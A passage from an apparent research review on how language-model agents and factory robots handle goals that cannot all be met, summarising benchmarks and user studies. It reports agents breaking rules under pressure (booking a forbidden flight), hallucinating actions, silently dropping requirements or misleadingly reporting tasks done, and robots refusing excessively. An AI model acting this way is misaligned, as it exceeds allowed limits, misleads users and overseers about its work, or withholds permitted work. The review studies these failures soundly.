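| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.2% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.0% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

The two models that stopped most reliably also completed the fewest solvable tasks. They may be more likely to stop on any task, but the published figures don't separate solvable tasks that a model gave up on from those it tried and failed.

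Models continued with impossible tasks most often in τ-bench, a collection of multi-turn retail and airline requests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued with 99.1% of them, and GPT-5.5 with 35.5%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that longer chains of steps make a missing tool harder to notice. Robot tasks often involve long chains too, so the averages may understate how often a model would continue with an impossible one.

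Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a model had continued, and in 91 of them the model gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They interpret such cases as correct answers that the models may have memorized from public test data, and count between 223 of them for GPT-5.5 and 678 for Qwen3.5-9B. However, these counts equal the total number of impossible tasks on which each model continued. They can't all be correct answers, because the paper also measures the cost of continuing until the task fails. It is therefore unclear how often the models knew the answer. A remembered answer may still be right when the task is to look something up, but a robot told to restock bins hasn't done the task if it reports them full without going to them.

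Two of three Qwen models were less likely to continue with impossible tasks when they wrote out their reasoning before acting. The share of impossible tasks continued fell from 75.7% to 61.1% for the 35B model and from 72.4% to 57.8% for the 122B model, but rose from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest model. With reasoning switched on, the largest model tended to suggest outside services to the user instead of stopping. Size didn't have a consistent effect either, since the 405B version of the older Llama 3.1 continued with impossible tasks more often than the 70B version.

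Splitting the work between two models had a much larger effect. In eight tests, one model listed the capabilities the task required and a second carried out the plan. These pairs continued on only 2.6% to 19.6% of the impossible tasks. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% by itself, while the pair in which it planned for GPT-OSS-120B continued on 2.6%. However, Cheng and colleagues ran the pairs only on impossible tasks, where a planner that always replied STOP would score a perfect 0%. The pairs may therefore also stop on many tasks they could have completed.

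FeasiGen provides little evidence about goal downgrading because STOP is the only correct answer to every impossible task. An agent that did the achievable part and reported the rest would count as failing. The four-job robot should do two jobs rather than stop. Its problem is also harder to recognize, because a missing tool is visible from the list at the start, but a time shortage shows only when the model adds up the durations.

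### Goals that turn out to be impossible partway through

Agents sometimes find out only partway through a task that they can't complete it. In July 2025, Zhang, Sun and colleagues published *MIRAGE-Bench*, which tests this situation. They let agents work on simulated websites, office software and desktops until the screen contradicted the goal, for example because the form lacked a field the user wanted filled in. They then saved the instruction, the steps so far and the current screen, and asked each model for its next action from that point.

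A separate model, o4-mini, judged the answers. An action was faithful if the agent recognized the problem and reported it, and hallucinated if the agent acted on something that wasn't there, such as a button it had invented. An action was incomplete if the agent kept searching without progress, neither inventing anything nor reporting the problem.

Among the 11 models with complete results, the share of hallucinated actions for unachievable goals ranged from 41.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 65.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. It was 45.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 59.3% for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues also tested six other situations, including ambiguous instructions and distracting pop-ups. Unachievable goals produced the most hallucinations for nine of the 11 models.

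Models that avoided hallucinating didn't usually report the problem. The published scores are consistent with one point for reporting the impossible goal and half a point for continuing to search. If that was the scoring, GPT-4o reported the impossible goal in about 8% of cases and kept searching in about a third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported it most often, in about 21% of cases, but hallucinated in 63.1%. A factory robot that keeps searching breaks no rule and makes no false claim, but it can use up all ten minutes looking for a wrench that isn't there.

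These percentages are rough, since o4-mini agreed with human judgments in only 75.6% of a sample of 160 cases. Zhang and colleagues also chose moments at which models were likely to fail, so the rates don't estimate how often an agent would fail during ordinary work. Each test ends after one action, so an agent can't notice that its click did nothing and correct itself.

A robot would face difficulties that these tests leave out. The agents received the screen as text that listed every button and field, so a field missing from the list didn't exist. If the wrench a robot needs isn't visible in its camera image, the robot doesn't know whether the wrench is missing or behind a box. It can therefore make the opposite mistake and give up a goal too early.

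### Working out what a user would give up

An agent that recognizes a conflict still has to choose which goal to give up, usually without a numerical value for each one. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, January 2026) tested whether language models can infer a user's priorities from a conversation about buying a car. Each of the 122 requests specifies the make, body style, transmission and drivetrain, and adds two or four requirements such as a maximum price or a minimum fuel economy. No car in the catalogue meets them all. In 81 requests, dropping any one of the added requirements would allow a match, so those requirements form a minimal unsolvable subset once the other specifications are fixed. In the other 41, only dropping one particular requirement would allow a match.

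Kurmaz assigned random weights to the added requirements, and GPT-5 wrote a short description of a person with those priorities. A language model then played this person and answered the agent's questions. The agent's choice counted as correct if it dropped the requirement with the lowest weight. Kurmaz compared three ways to infer the weights:

- **Local weighting:** the agent asks about each requirement separately and gives it a score between 0 and 1 based on the answer.
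- **Global weighting:** the agent reads the whole conversation and then divides a total weight of 1 among the requirements.
- **Pairwise ranking:** the agent compares every two requirements, in both orders, and ranks them by the number of comparisons they win.

Neither of the two baselines used preferences. The greedy method dropped the requirement whose removal left the fewest matching cars, as long as at least one remained. In the solver-style method, the model expressed the requirements formally, and a program identified the conflict and possible repairs. The table shows how often each method dropped the correct requirement when the agent used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

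| Method | Four requirements, one possible repair | Four requirements, any repair works | Two requirements, any repair works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.9% | 12.5% | 48.8% |
| Solver-style | 14.6% | 10.0% | 22.0% |
| Local weighting | 46.3% | 55.0% | 63.4% |
| Global weighting | 65.9% | 40.0% | 65.9% |
| Pairwise ranking | 48.8% | 12.5% | 48.8% |

Where any repair works, choosing at random would be right 25% of the time with four requirements and 50% with two. Local weighting was clearly better than chance with four requirements, but with two, even the best method was only about 16 percentage points above chance. According to Kurmaz's summary, all three methods beat the baselines, but pairwise ranking only tied with the greedy method in two of these columns.

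Kurmaz also trained Qwen3-8B on 80% of the requests and tested it on the rest. With global weighting, the share of correct choices rose from 40% to 56%. With local weighting, the agent dropped the correct requirement and then recommended the best remaining car in 48% of requests, up from 36%. The test set had only about 25 requests, so each one changes the result by about four percentage points. Part of the training also taught the model to play the user, so some of the improvement may come from the simulated user giving clearer answers than a real customer might.

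The method could also fail in a factory because people often don't mention what they take for granted. A supervisor may talk at length about the bins and never mention the guard because it seems obvious that the guard has to go back on. An agent that infers importance from the conversation could then conclude that the guard matters least. A customer can ignore a poor car recommendation, but the robot may have left the machine without a guard before anyone sees its choice.

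### Goals that disappear without a report

Kurmaz's results also contain evidence that agents drop goals without saying so. No car met all the requirements, so an agent that found one without relaxing any of them must have missed or misread a requirement. With Qwen3-8B, this happened in up to 36.6% of requests, depending on the method and the type of request, and with Llama 3 8B in up to 45%. The agent then recommended a car that failed at least one of the user's requirements, and it had no record of a conflict to report.

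A better ranking could fix a bad choice between known goals, but it wouldn't help here because the missing requirement isn't in the ranking. Asking about requirements one at a time seems to reduce the problem. With four requirements and any repair possible, Qwen3-8B never missed the conflict under local weighting, but missed it in 12.5% of requests under global weighting and 30% under pairwise ranking.

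Zhang and colleagues observed a similar failure in a simulated office. Some weaker models messaged a colleague to get information and then declared the task complete, even though the colleague had replied with a question. One agent wrote in its final message that it had asked about the issue. That was true, but a user who read only that message wouldn't know the agent had given up on getting an answer.

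An engineer who wanted to measure how often the four-job robot drops goals without reporting it would have to compare its final report with the workplace, job by job. A success rate isn't enough, because it counts an openly dropped goal and one falsely reported as done as the same failure. The software around the model can prevent some of these omissions by keeping its own list of the four jobs and requiring a status for each, preferably based on a sensor reading instead of the model's text.

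### A solver for the conflict, a language model for the repair

A solver can identify a conflict reliably, and a language model can explain it and suggest what to change. Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff (May 2026), in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*, combined the two for a modular production system in their laboratory. The user states a request in ordinary language and confirms the goal the system has matched to it. A solver that handles both logic and arithmetic then looks for a plan and, if there is none, returns a minimal set of conditions that can't all hold. GPT-4o uses these conditions to propose a change. The software edits its description of the task and runs the solver again only after the user approves. GPT-4o mini handles the other language tasks.

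This division of work is better than asking a language model whether a task is possible, because the solver determines the answer. ContextMatters also uses a model to propose easier goals and a planner to check them, but unlike the system described here, it doesn't require a person to approve each change.

Vieira da Silva and colleagues tested the system on 23 cases. They ran each of the 13 planning cases five times and counted a case as successful only if every run met all the criteria. The system succeeded in all four cases that had a plan, in three of the four that had none, and in all five that required it to change the task description and then replan.

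In the unsolvable case that didn't fully succeed, the user wanted a product transported to station 15 and drilled to a depth of 2 mm. The conveyor couldn't reach station 15, and the drilling module could only produce depths between 5 and 10 mm. The model correctly found both conflicts. It should have proposed replacing station 15 with station 7, at the end of the conveyor, but in two of five runs it proposed station 3, where the product already was. That change made the task solvable, and the solver returned a valid plan that left out the transport, because the new destination required no movement.

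In the other repair, the model proposed drilling to a depth of 5 mm instead of 2 mm. This replaces the goal instead of weakening it, and in a thin part, a deeper hole could be worse than no hole. The criteria for unsolvable cases were whether the system had identified the affected capabilities, described the conflicts and made a concrete proposal. For the five cases with changes, the only criteria were whether the software had applied the change and found a plan. None of these criteria directly measures whether a user would want the result.

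One of those five cases contained the same two conflicts, and the solver reported the second only after the user had approved a repair for the first. A user might accept a deeper hole to save the job and then learn that the product can't reach its destination either. Listing all the minimal conflicts before asking for approval would avoid this but require more computation.

In another case, the user reported that the conveyor was defective. The system asked for permission to remove the conveyor from the task description, then found a plan that used other equipment. No goal had to change, because the report only corrected the system's information about the plant. An approval screen should distinguish correcting a fact from lowering a goal, since the two may otherwise look like the same edit.

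The approval step prevented unauthorized changes in all the tests, but it would prevent unwanted changes only if the user noticed that "station 3" means "leave the product where it is". Vieira da Silva and colleagues leave tests with real non-expert users to future work. They also used only one production system, whose equipment and limits were already in a formal description. A robot in a less orderly workplace might not have such a description for the solver to check.

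### Breaking a rule instead of giving up the goal

If an agent can't reach its goal within the rules, it may break a rule. Jiang and Tang studied this in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (March 2026), using simulated travel planning, web tasks, tool use and a medical scenario. Strict rules made the goals difficult or impossible to achieve. In one example, a traveller urgently needs to be in Tokyo by nine, but the agent may not book flights and the fastest train arrives five hours late. After checking the trains, the agent decided to book a flight as an exception. Without the urgent wording, it replied that no permitted route would arrive in time.

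Jiang and Tang measured the average share of applicable rules that an agent followed at each step. Under pressure, this share fell for all five models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. It fell most for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 69.2% to 46.8%. For GPT-4o, it fell from 71.1% to 54.5%, while the share of goals achieved rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. Llama 3 70B also achieved slightly more goals under pressure, but the other three models achieved fewer, even though they too broke rules more often.

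The success measure counts a goal as achieved even if the agent broke a rule on the way, although for impossible tasks it requires a justified refusal. A supervisor who saw only GPT-4o's success rate would therefore wrongly conclude that it worked better under pressure.

Jiang and Tang also tried separating the part of the agent that plans from the urgent messages and setbacks. The gains were modest, though they describe the method as effective. Under pressure, rule-following rose from 54.5% to 56.1% for GPT-4o and from 46.8% to 55.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recovered about a tenth of the loss caused by pressure for GPT-4o and two fifths for Gemini. Repeating the rules prominently in the instructions worked better for Qwen3-32B, raising rule-following from 32.8% to 40.9%, compared with 35.4% for separation. But for GPT-4o, repeating the rules lowered rule-following to 51.1%, and asking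 the model to review its own plan lowered it to 52.9%.

They regard their results as a lower bound on the real risk, because the consequences in a simulation are only hypothetical. That bound may not hold for factory robots, which can have physical safeguards that a travel agent in a text simulation lacks. These may stop a robot whatever it plans to do. However, a robot that breaks a rule could hurt people, unlike the simulated agent.

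A refusal isn't a permanent safeguard. *Refusals That Bend* (Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, September 2026) reported that 20.2% of 846 refusals of unsafe tasks by the robot planner Gemini Robotics-ER 2 did not always hold when the scene changed, though no robot carried out any of the plans. By contrast, a certificate of unsolvability remains valid until the task description changes.

The factory robot's rule about the shared zone therefore shouldn't appear only in the model's instructions. If a separate program enforces the rule as a precondition, a plan that ignores it will fail, and the model will have to give up a job or reorder the jobs.

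## Letting a person choose which goals to drop

Kurmaz's agent tried to infer from a conversation what a customer would give up. A designer can avoid this guesswork by having the planner work out which goals can be achieved together and letting the customer choose which ones to keep. The planner then needs no utilities.

### Preferences that nobody has written down

Eifler and Hoffmann write that people in space mission control, production planning and robot-aided disaster recovery rarely know all their goals and preferences at the start. One plan may also have to satisfy several groups of researchers at a control centre, so no single set of utilities represents them all. People can change their minds too. A supervisor who thinks restocking is the most important job may reconsider after learning that it takes six of the robot's ten minutes.

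Some preferences become clear only when people see the options. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8. The traveller might gladly accept a lower-rated restaurant at less than half the price, but can't say beforehand how much lower, because that depends on which restaurants there are. A planner that treats 3.8 as a strict minimum will never offer a lower-rated restaurant.

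In their tests on 88 trips, a planner that followed the original request found an acceptable plan 12% of the time. Adding one correct trade-off to the request raised this to 55%. They then compared two agents that each used ten pieces of feedback to discover such trade-offs. One asked about preferences, and the other showed plans that didn't meet the original request. They scored each revised request from 0 to 100 by how well the plans it allowed matched the plans the traveller would accept. Showing plans scored 9.7 points higher than asking with one language model and 11.2 points higher with another. These differences are large, since the best of 14 existing agent systems scored only 14.

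The traveller in these tests was a program with fixed, hidden preferences. The result shows that an agent learns more from reactions to plans than from answers to questions, but not whether people form their preferences while looking at plans. Twenty people checked the program's choices on behalf of a traveller described to them. In 11 of 12 scenarios, most of them agreed with the program, and in the other they were evenly split.

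A planner could show the user every reasonable alternative. Grastien and colleagues suggest that when a planner doesn't know which soft goals the user prefers, it should return every plan for which no other plan achieves all the same goals and more. For the four-job robot, this gives a list of five pairs. For a family's day with 19 possible activities, an example from an experiment by Fouilhé and colleagues, the list would have 313 entries, one for each minimal correction set.

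### Enforce, plan, ask, revise

Iterative planning lets a user explore a long menu a few entries at a time. Smith proposed the approach in 2012, and Eifler and Hoffmann built a web tool for it. Each round has four steps:

1. The user selects some goals to enforce, and the planner treats them as hard goals for this round.
2. The planner returns a plan that achieves them or reports that no such plan exists.
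3. The user asks why a goal is missing or why there is no plan, and the program answers with the conflicts.
4. The user changes the selection and starts the next round.

The planner in step 2 doesn't aim for any goals beyond the enforced ones, though its plan may achieve some of them by chance.

Fouilhé and colleagues compute the answers in step 3 from the minimal unsolvable subsets and minimal correction sets. Let T be the goals that the current plan achieves, F the goals it misses, and X the missed goals that the user asks about. For "Why not X?", the program returns the sets

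C ∖ X, for every minimal unsolvable subset C ⊆ T ∪ X.

For "How can I get X?", it returns the sets

R ∖ F, for every minimal correction set R that shares no goal with X.

In both answers, it leaves out any set that contains a smaller set from the same answer. To add X to the plan, the user has to drop either at least one goal from every set in the first answer or every goal in one set from the second.

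Suppose the supervisor of the four-job robot starts by enforcing the guard and the bins. The planner finds no plan, and when she asks why, the program reports that the robot can't do both. She keeps the guard. The planner now returns a plan that refits the guard and also happens to load the fixture.

She asks why the robot doesn't inspect the batch. The plan achieves A and B, and the only conflict among A, B and C is {A,B,C}, so the program reports that the inspection doesn't fit with both the guard and the fixture. She asks how the robot could do it anyway, and the program lists two options, dropping the guard or dropping the fixture. She knows the part for the fixture won't arrive until the afternoon, so she enforces the guard and the inspection. The planner returns a plan that takes eight minutes.

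This pair earns 12 points under the original utilities, the fewest of the five pairs that fit. A planner maximizing utility would not have proposed it, because nobody had entered the late delivery in the table.

### Testing whether explanations help

Eifler and Hoffmann tested their tool in 2020 with six planning researchers from their own group at Saarland University. The task was the two-truck delivery example from the conflict analysis, with each desired property now worth one to three points. Everyone had at most ten rounds, but only three of the six participants could ask questions about the plans.

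The three who could ask questions all reached nine points, out of a stated maximum of 14, and needed 6.3 rounds on average. In the other group, one person gave up after five rounds, and the other two averaged 8.5 points and used all ten rounds. Including the person who gave up lowers that group's average to 7.3 points, but Eifler and Hoffmann base their main comparison on the other five people. They call the study preliminary and consider a statistical analysis inadequate for such a small sample.

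The participants who could ask questions rated the explanations 3.66 out of 5 for helpfulness. Almost all the participants began by enforcing a set of goals that no plan could achieve, and most complained that they couldn't ask why. At the time, the tool could explain only existing plans.

In 2022, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues reported a much larger study in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*. They recruited crowd workers online and had 100 people work on each of three tasks, half with explanations and half without. Many took part in more than one task. Participants had up to 30 minutes and earned a bonus that grew with the utility of their best plan.

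| Task | Desired properties | Minimal conflicts | Advantage of having explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's Afternoon: family errands | 13 | 25 | significant throughout |
| Transport: deliveries with limited fuel | 15 | 37 | significant from minute 15 |
| Rovers: collecting and sending data on Mars | 14 | 102 | not significant |

The group with explanations had a higher average in every task, but the paper shows the size of the difference only in charts. In Rovers, the two groups were nearly equal at the end (p = 0.88). Eifler and colleagues suspect that this task was too complex for newcomers, because people who had used the tool before did better. But even among these people, the advantage of explanations wasn't significant (p = 0.40 after 30 minutes).

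The comparison may also favour the explanations. Eifler and colleagues removed participants who could ask questions but never did, which excluded about a quarter of first-time users. People who ignore a feature may also put less effort into the task, and this filter couldn't remove similar people from the group without explanations. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier report by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues with 40 participants per task, shows the imbalance. In the first task, they removed nine of the 29 people with access to explanations and two of the 22 without.

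Some participants in the earlier study misread the conflicts. Three asked whether achieving one goal in a conflict ruled out just one of the others or all of them. Eifler and colleagues comment that it rules out all of them, but this answer is also easy to misread. It means that a plan can't achieve all the others together, so dropping one of them is enough. A supervisor who misunderstood this might give up both the guard and the fixture to get the inspection.

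Conflict sets also left some questions unanswered. Among the participants without explanations, seven wanted to know which goals were incompatible, but 13 asked about the rules of the task itself, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. One wanted to know why certain goals couldn't be achieved together, which a list of conflicts doesn't explain.

All these experiments assigned each goal a number of points, although the tool is meant for people who have no such numbers. Eifler and Hoffmann acknowledge the contradiction but argue that without points, participants with no stake in the deliveries would have had no reason to prefer one plan to another. But once the points are known, an oversubscription planner can solve the task without help from a person. The results are therefore evidence that explanations help people understand conflicts, but they don't show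 whether people with preferences of their own would end up with plans they like better.

### Turning conflicts into a conversation

In March 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the same conflict information. With the template interface, users chose a question from a fixed list and received every relevant set in a standard sentence. With the chat interface, they typed questions in their own words or clicked suggested ones. One language-model agent translated the question into a formal query, the conflict program computed the answer, and another agent put it into ordinary language. All the agents used GPT-4.1-mini.

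The 131 participants were lay people recruited online. Each had 15 minutes to choose among the 19 family activities, which had 224 minimal conflicts. The activities were worth one to three points each, and only the participants knew the values. They saw which activities a plan achieved or missed, but not the plan itself.

| | Chat | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average best utility (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
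| Participants who reached the maximum | 10 | 9 |
| Average time | 13.9 min | 14.0 min |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in utility is less than a tenth of a standard deviation and isn't statistically significant, but chat users rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. They asked half as many questions as template users, but a single chat question could trigger several queries, so the conflict program answered more queries for them (41.7 on average). Chat users who asked more questions also tended to score higher (r = 0.33), a pattern not seen among template users. Fouilhé and colleagues think this suggests that engaging with the chat helps, though more motivated people may have both asked more and tried harder.

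About one participant in seven found the best plan. A common strategy in the 2022 study was to start with the most valuable goals. That would have misled people here, because the best plan leaves out the parent's drink with friends, one of only five activities worth three points.

Fouilhé and colleagues didn't measure whether the chat explanations stayed true to the solver's output. They instructed the model to rely only on the conflicts and corrections it received, but treated checking its summaries as beyond the paper's scope. They did check 100 translated questions and found 91 correct. In most of the errors, the system either asked for a needless clarification or passed a question straight to the explaining agent when it should have queried the conflict program first, which left the agent with no new solver result to explain.

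An unfaithful explanation could make a supervisor drop a goal unnecessarily. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* that a language model on its own may claim that a user's alternative is impossible when it isn't. Their system explains recommendations such as degree plans. When a student asks why it suggests one course instead of another, it turns the student's alternative into a constraint and has a solver check whether any plan with that constraint would be better than the recommended one. If not, the solver returns a minimal set of conflicting constraints. A program labels these in plain language and arranges them in a graph that shows how they are related, and the language model writes its explanation from the graph.

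With the graph, the explanations contained more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors than without it, but some errors remained. For the four-job robot, a program could check each conflict in the model's answer against the solver's list before the supervisor sees the answer. The chat interface already has a similar safeguard, which shows users how it has interpreted their questions.

### Knowledge that the planner lacks

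The supervisor's news about the late delivery changed which goals she wanted, but people may also know things that change how a robot should pursue its goals. Singh, Miller and Reid (2021), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, tested whether people can pass on such knowledge to a planner without changing its description of the world. They asked 24 people to supervise simulated drones that photographed targets, visited sites and delivered pallets.

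In each of six tasks, participants saw a finished plan and then received news that the planner couldn't represent. In one task, the news was that fog covered two squares of the map. Participants drew up a better plan by hand and wrote down, in ordinary language, what they would tell the planner. In the fog task, many told the planner not to take photographs in certain squares. Singh and colleagues translated these instructions into PDDL3 preferences, and the planner made a new plan.

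They scored the plans with a model that included the news, awarding points for achieved goals and subtracting one point for each action. The new plans scored 10.2% higher than the original ones on average, with gains of 6.7% to 12.9% depending on the task. They still scored 8.2% below the best possible plans. Of the 144 sets of instructions, nine brought no improvement, and one of those made the plan worse because the participant had misunderstood the news.

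Participants contributed most when they stated what mattered and left the details to the planner. In the fog task, many of their own plans had a drone take its photograph and then cross three squares to the next site. The planner found another place to take the photograph, only one square from the next site. In a different task, the instructions didn't control the drones as intended, and the participants' own plans scored higher. Singh and colleagues believe that people would have corrected these instructions if they had seen the resulting plans, but the experiment had no second round in which to do so.

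A better plan may also surprise the person who asked for it. In the later tasks, participants gave more of these open instructions, and the planner's plans differed more from their own. On average, the planner's version left out 6.5 of the actions in a participant's plan, up from 5.5 in the first three tasks. Singh and colleagues warn that such differences could reduce operators' trust, though they didn't measure it.

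None of these studies involved trained operators choosing goals in their own work. The participants in the 2020 study were planning researchers, and those in the larger studies by Eifler and colleagues and by Fouilhé and colleagues were crowd workers. Singh and colleagues' participants had backgrounds such as defence science and government, and over half had a computer science qualification, but they only played the role of drone operators. Fouilhé and colleagues collected the question types for their chat study in an interview with future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. They expect experts to ask more complex questions than lay people, but haven't tested this.

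### The price of asking

The participants in the chat study needed about 14 minutes to choose their activities, longer than the factory robot has for all its work. Fouilhé and colleagues had already computed every conflict to avoid delays. Eifler and colleagues limited the computation of a new plan to 30 seconds, but four participants in the earlier study still complained about slow planning. In the drone study, planning with the participants' instructions took 55 seconds on average, compared with less than a second for the original plans. Translating the instructions by hand took about half an hour for six tasks. A language model could translate them much faster, but Fouilhé and colleagues switched off their translator for new goals during the experiment.

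People also stop before finding the best plan. In the earlier study by Eifler and colleagues, many participants left once they had reached 60% of the available points, the threshold for the first bonus. A busy supervisor may likewise accept the first plan that seems good enough.

The robot can save time by working while the supervisor decides. Once she has enforced the guard, she still has to choose between the fixture and the inspection. The robot needs five minutes for the guard in either case, so it can start on that immediately. She then has until minute 6 to choose the fixture or minute 7 to choose the inspection. If nobody answers in time, the robot still needs default utilities or priorities.

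How a program presents the options can also influence the choice. In the chat study, participants clicked on a suggestion for 61.7% of their questions, and the system often suggested asking whether they could add another goal while keeping the current ones. This question steers people away from swapping one goal for another. If the factory supervisor has selected the guard and the inspection, the answer is always no, because no three jobs fit. She might then stop, although she could swap the inspection for the fixture and gain a point.

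With hundreds of correction sets, a program also has to decide which to mention first. It doesn't know what the goals are worth to the user, so the shortest suggestion may be to drop the one goal she cares about most. None of these studies varied the order of the options to see how much the order matters. For the four-job robot, the program can avoid the problem by listing all five pairs, with the jobs each one leaves undone.

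## What operators and safety engineers accept in collaborative robotics

A supervisor may choose which jobs to drop, but an operator has to work beside the robot while it does the rest, and a safety engineer has to approve the installation beforehand. Either could object to a plan the supervisor likes. Three arXiv searches and one web search found no study that asked operators or safety engineers to judge plans that drop goals. The searches didn't include the terms "robot refusal" and "conflicting requirements", so they may have missed such a study. The evidence below is therefore indirect and comes mostly from people who were asked other questions.

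### Losing a job or losing a safeguard

Accepting the loss of a production goal, such as filling the bins, is different from accepting the loss of a safety requirement, such as not driving through the shared zone while someone is standing there. A robot that stops for a person gives up some production to keep people safe. Support for stopping therefore isn't evidence that people would let the robot break a safety requirement, and it doesn't show how much unfinished work they would tolerate.

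Refitting the machine guard is one of the robot's four jobs, and the planner gives it a utility like any other. A missing guard is only unfinished work while the machine is off, but it becomes a hazard once somebody starts the machine. An operator who accepts a plan that loads the fixture and restocks the bins but leaves the guard off may assume that the machine will stay locked until the guard is back on. A questionnaire that asked only whether the plan was acceptable would not reveal this assumption.

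### A robot that refuses to lift a crate

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) uses ten written scenarios in which somebody asks a robot to do something clearly risky, in a place such as a warehouse, a hospital or a laboratory. In one, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can lift the crate anyway, refuse because it might harm itself or others, or say that it can't lift the crate safely but can bring a dolly.

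Each of the 54 participants read all ten scenarios, with one of the three types of response chosen at random for each scenario, giving 540 scenario ratings, or about 180 per type. Participants rated the robot from 1 to 7 on appropriateness, safety, trust, empathy, blame and risk. Across all ten scenarios, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused with an expression of concern and 6.20 when it refused and offered an alternative. Participants trusted the robot much more when it refused, but the scores for the two types of refusal are too close to rank them.

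The refusal involving the dolly changes only the method, since the crate still gets moved, while the other refusal leaves the crate where it is. Participants nevertheless trusted the robot about equally after either refusal, which suggests that they didn't hold an abandoned task against it when the task was dangerous. Danger doesn't justify leaving the bins empty when a robot has simply run out of time, and none of the scenarios tested such a case.

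The raters had an average age of 22 and mostly lived in Ukraine. About 41% had some previous contact with robotics, but the paper doesn't give their occupations. They read about the robot instead of working with it, and nobody depended on the crate. The robot also never refused without giving a reason, so the ratings don't show how much the explanation affected them.

Kuzmenko and Shvai also built a simulation in which software learns when a robot should refuse a command. A robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2% of risky commands. The rate was 25.8% for a robot that refused above a fixed level of estimated risk, and 0.5% for one trained to decide when to refuse. The trained robot refused about 19 times per episode, against 11 for the fixed rule, and a smaller share of its refusals was justified (78% against 91%). But simulated trust in the trained robot was higher, at 0.98 on a scale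 from 0 to 1, against 0.26 for the fixed rule.

That result doesn't show how people react to needless refusals, because the formula for simulated trust has terms for safe outcomes, violations and explanations, but none for refusing a harmless request. A supervisor may well lose patience with a robot that keeps dropping jobs it could have finished. Kuzmenko and Shvai expect this too, writing that excessive refusal erodes trust.

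### Stops and speed limits that override the task

The international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Pereira, Baumann and colleagues, in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, list four ways in which its first part allows a robot to work in a shared space:

- **Safety-rated monitored stop:** the robot stops when a person enters the workspace and resumes when the person leaves.
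- **Hand guiding:** a person moves the robot with a hand-held device.
- **Speed and separation monitoring:** people may enter, but the robot limits its speed and its distance to them.
- **Power and force limiting:** the robot's power and possible impact force stay low enough to make a collision less severe.

These rules apply regardless of what the robot's task is worth. The robot has to stop for a person whether it is restocking the bins for eight points or inspecting the batch for six, and the planner can only use the time that remains. A speed limit can also make the robot drop a goal, even if the robot never has to stop. If it has to work at half speed while someone is nearby, restocking takes 12 minutes instead of six and no longer fits in the ten minutes the robot has.

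The list comes from an edition of the standard published before 2025. The 2025 edition incorporates requirements for collaborative applications that ISO first published separately in 2016 as the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Curzi, Callari and Lohse (2026) note in *Middle managers' agency in shaping socially disruptive technologies* that the latest standards treat "collaborative robot" as an outdated term and refer to "collaborative applications". An engineer planning an installation needs the current text for the exact requirements.

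The newer term emphasizes how a robot is used. The reason, according to Callari, Curzi and Lohse in *Realising human-robot collaboration in manufacturing*, is that attaching an unsafe tool or process to a robot makes it unsafe, whatever protective features it has. Several people interviewed for *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020) likewise said they judge the safety of the whole system. A robot that moves sharp-edged parts, for example, may be unsuitable for close work with people even if the arm itself is harmless.

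This makes goal downgrading harder to approve, because a robot that changes its jobs also changes its application. The four-job robot can do any of five pairs of jobs in either order, which gives ten possible sequences, not counting interruptions. *The State of Industrial Robotics* warns that the risks of a changing workcell may be hard to assess. An engineer could keep the assessment manageable by approving each job separately and letting the planner choose only among approved jobs. This works if the jobs don't affect each other's risks, but a plan that leaves out the guard would still need its own check.

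### Stopping or slowing down for a person

Pereira and colleagues tested how people react to two of these modes. In the stopping version, the software surrounded the robot's workspace with a virtual cage and stopped the robot as soon as a person entered. The cage extended beyond the workspace by a safety distance of

S = K · T + C = 2.0 m/s × 0.186 s + 0 = 0.372 m,

where K is the assumed top speed of the person, T is the time the system needs to detect the person and stop the robot, and C is how far someone could reach in before the sensors noticed.

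The slowing version checks each short step before the robot takes it. The software calculates everywhere the person could reach in the time the robot needs to take the step and then brake to a halt, and everywhere the robot would pass through. If the two regions overlap, the robot brakes along its planned path. It can therefore keep working while a person is at the other side of the workspace. Both versions aim to guarantee that a moving robot never touches anyone, as long as the assumptions about sensors and human speed hold.

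The 28 participants were between 22 and 30 years old and had little or no experience with robots. They weren't industrial workers, although the paper's note to practitioners calls them "workers". Each person assembled a children's jigsaw puzzle by fetching the pieces one at a time from the base of a moving robot. They did this 12 times over three days, always with the same version of the robot.

| | Slowing robot (15 people) | Stopping robot (13 people) |
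|---|---|---|
| Median time lost by the robot per trial | 36.2 s | 56.6 s |
| Median time to finish the puzzle | 137.4 s | 128.5 s |
| Agreed that they needed more time to adapt | 6 | 1 |
| Found it annoying when the robot waited | 1 | 1 |

The slowing robot lost 36% less time than the stopping robot. The difference in puzzle times wasn't statistically significant. After one trial, the two groups felt about equally safe (p = 0.28). Both felt safer after 12 trials, but by then the group with the stopping robot felt significantly safer than the other (p = 0.01). Pereira and colleagues suggest this was because the stopping robot stopped earlier and farther away. A factory that tried both versions for a few minutes could have missed the difference in how safe people felt.

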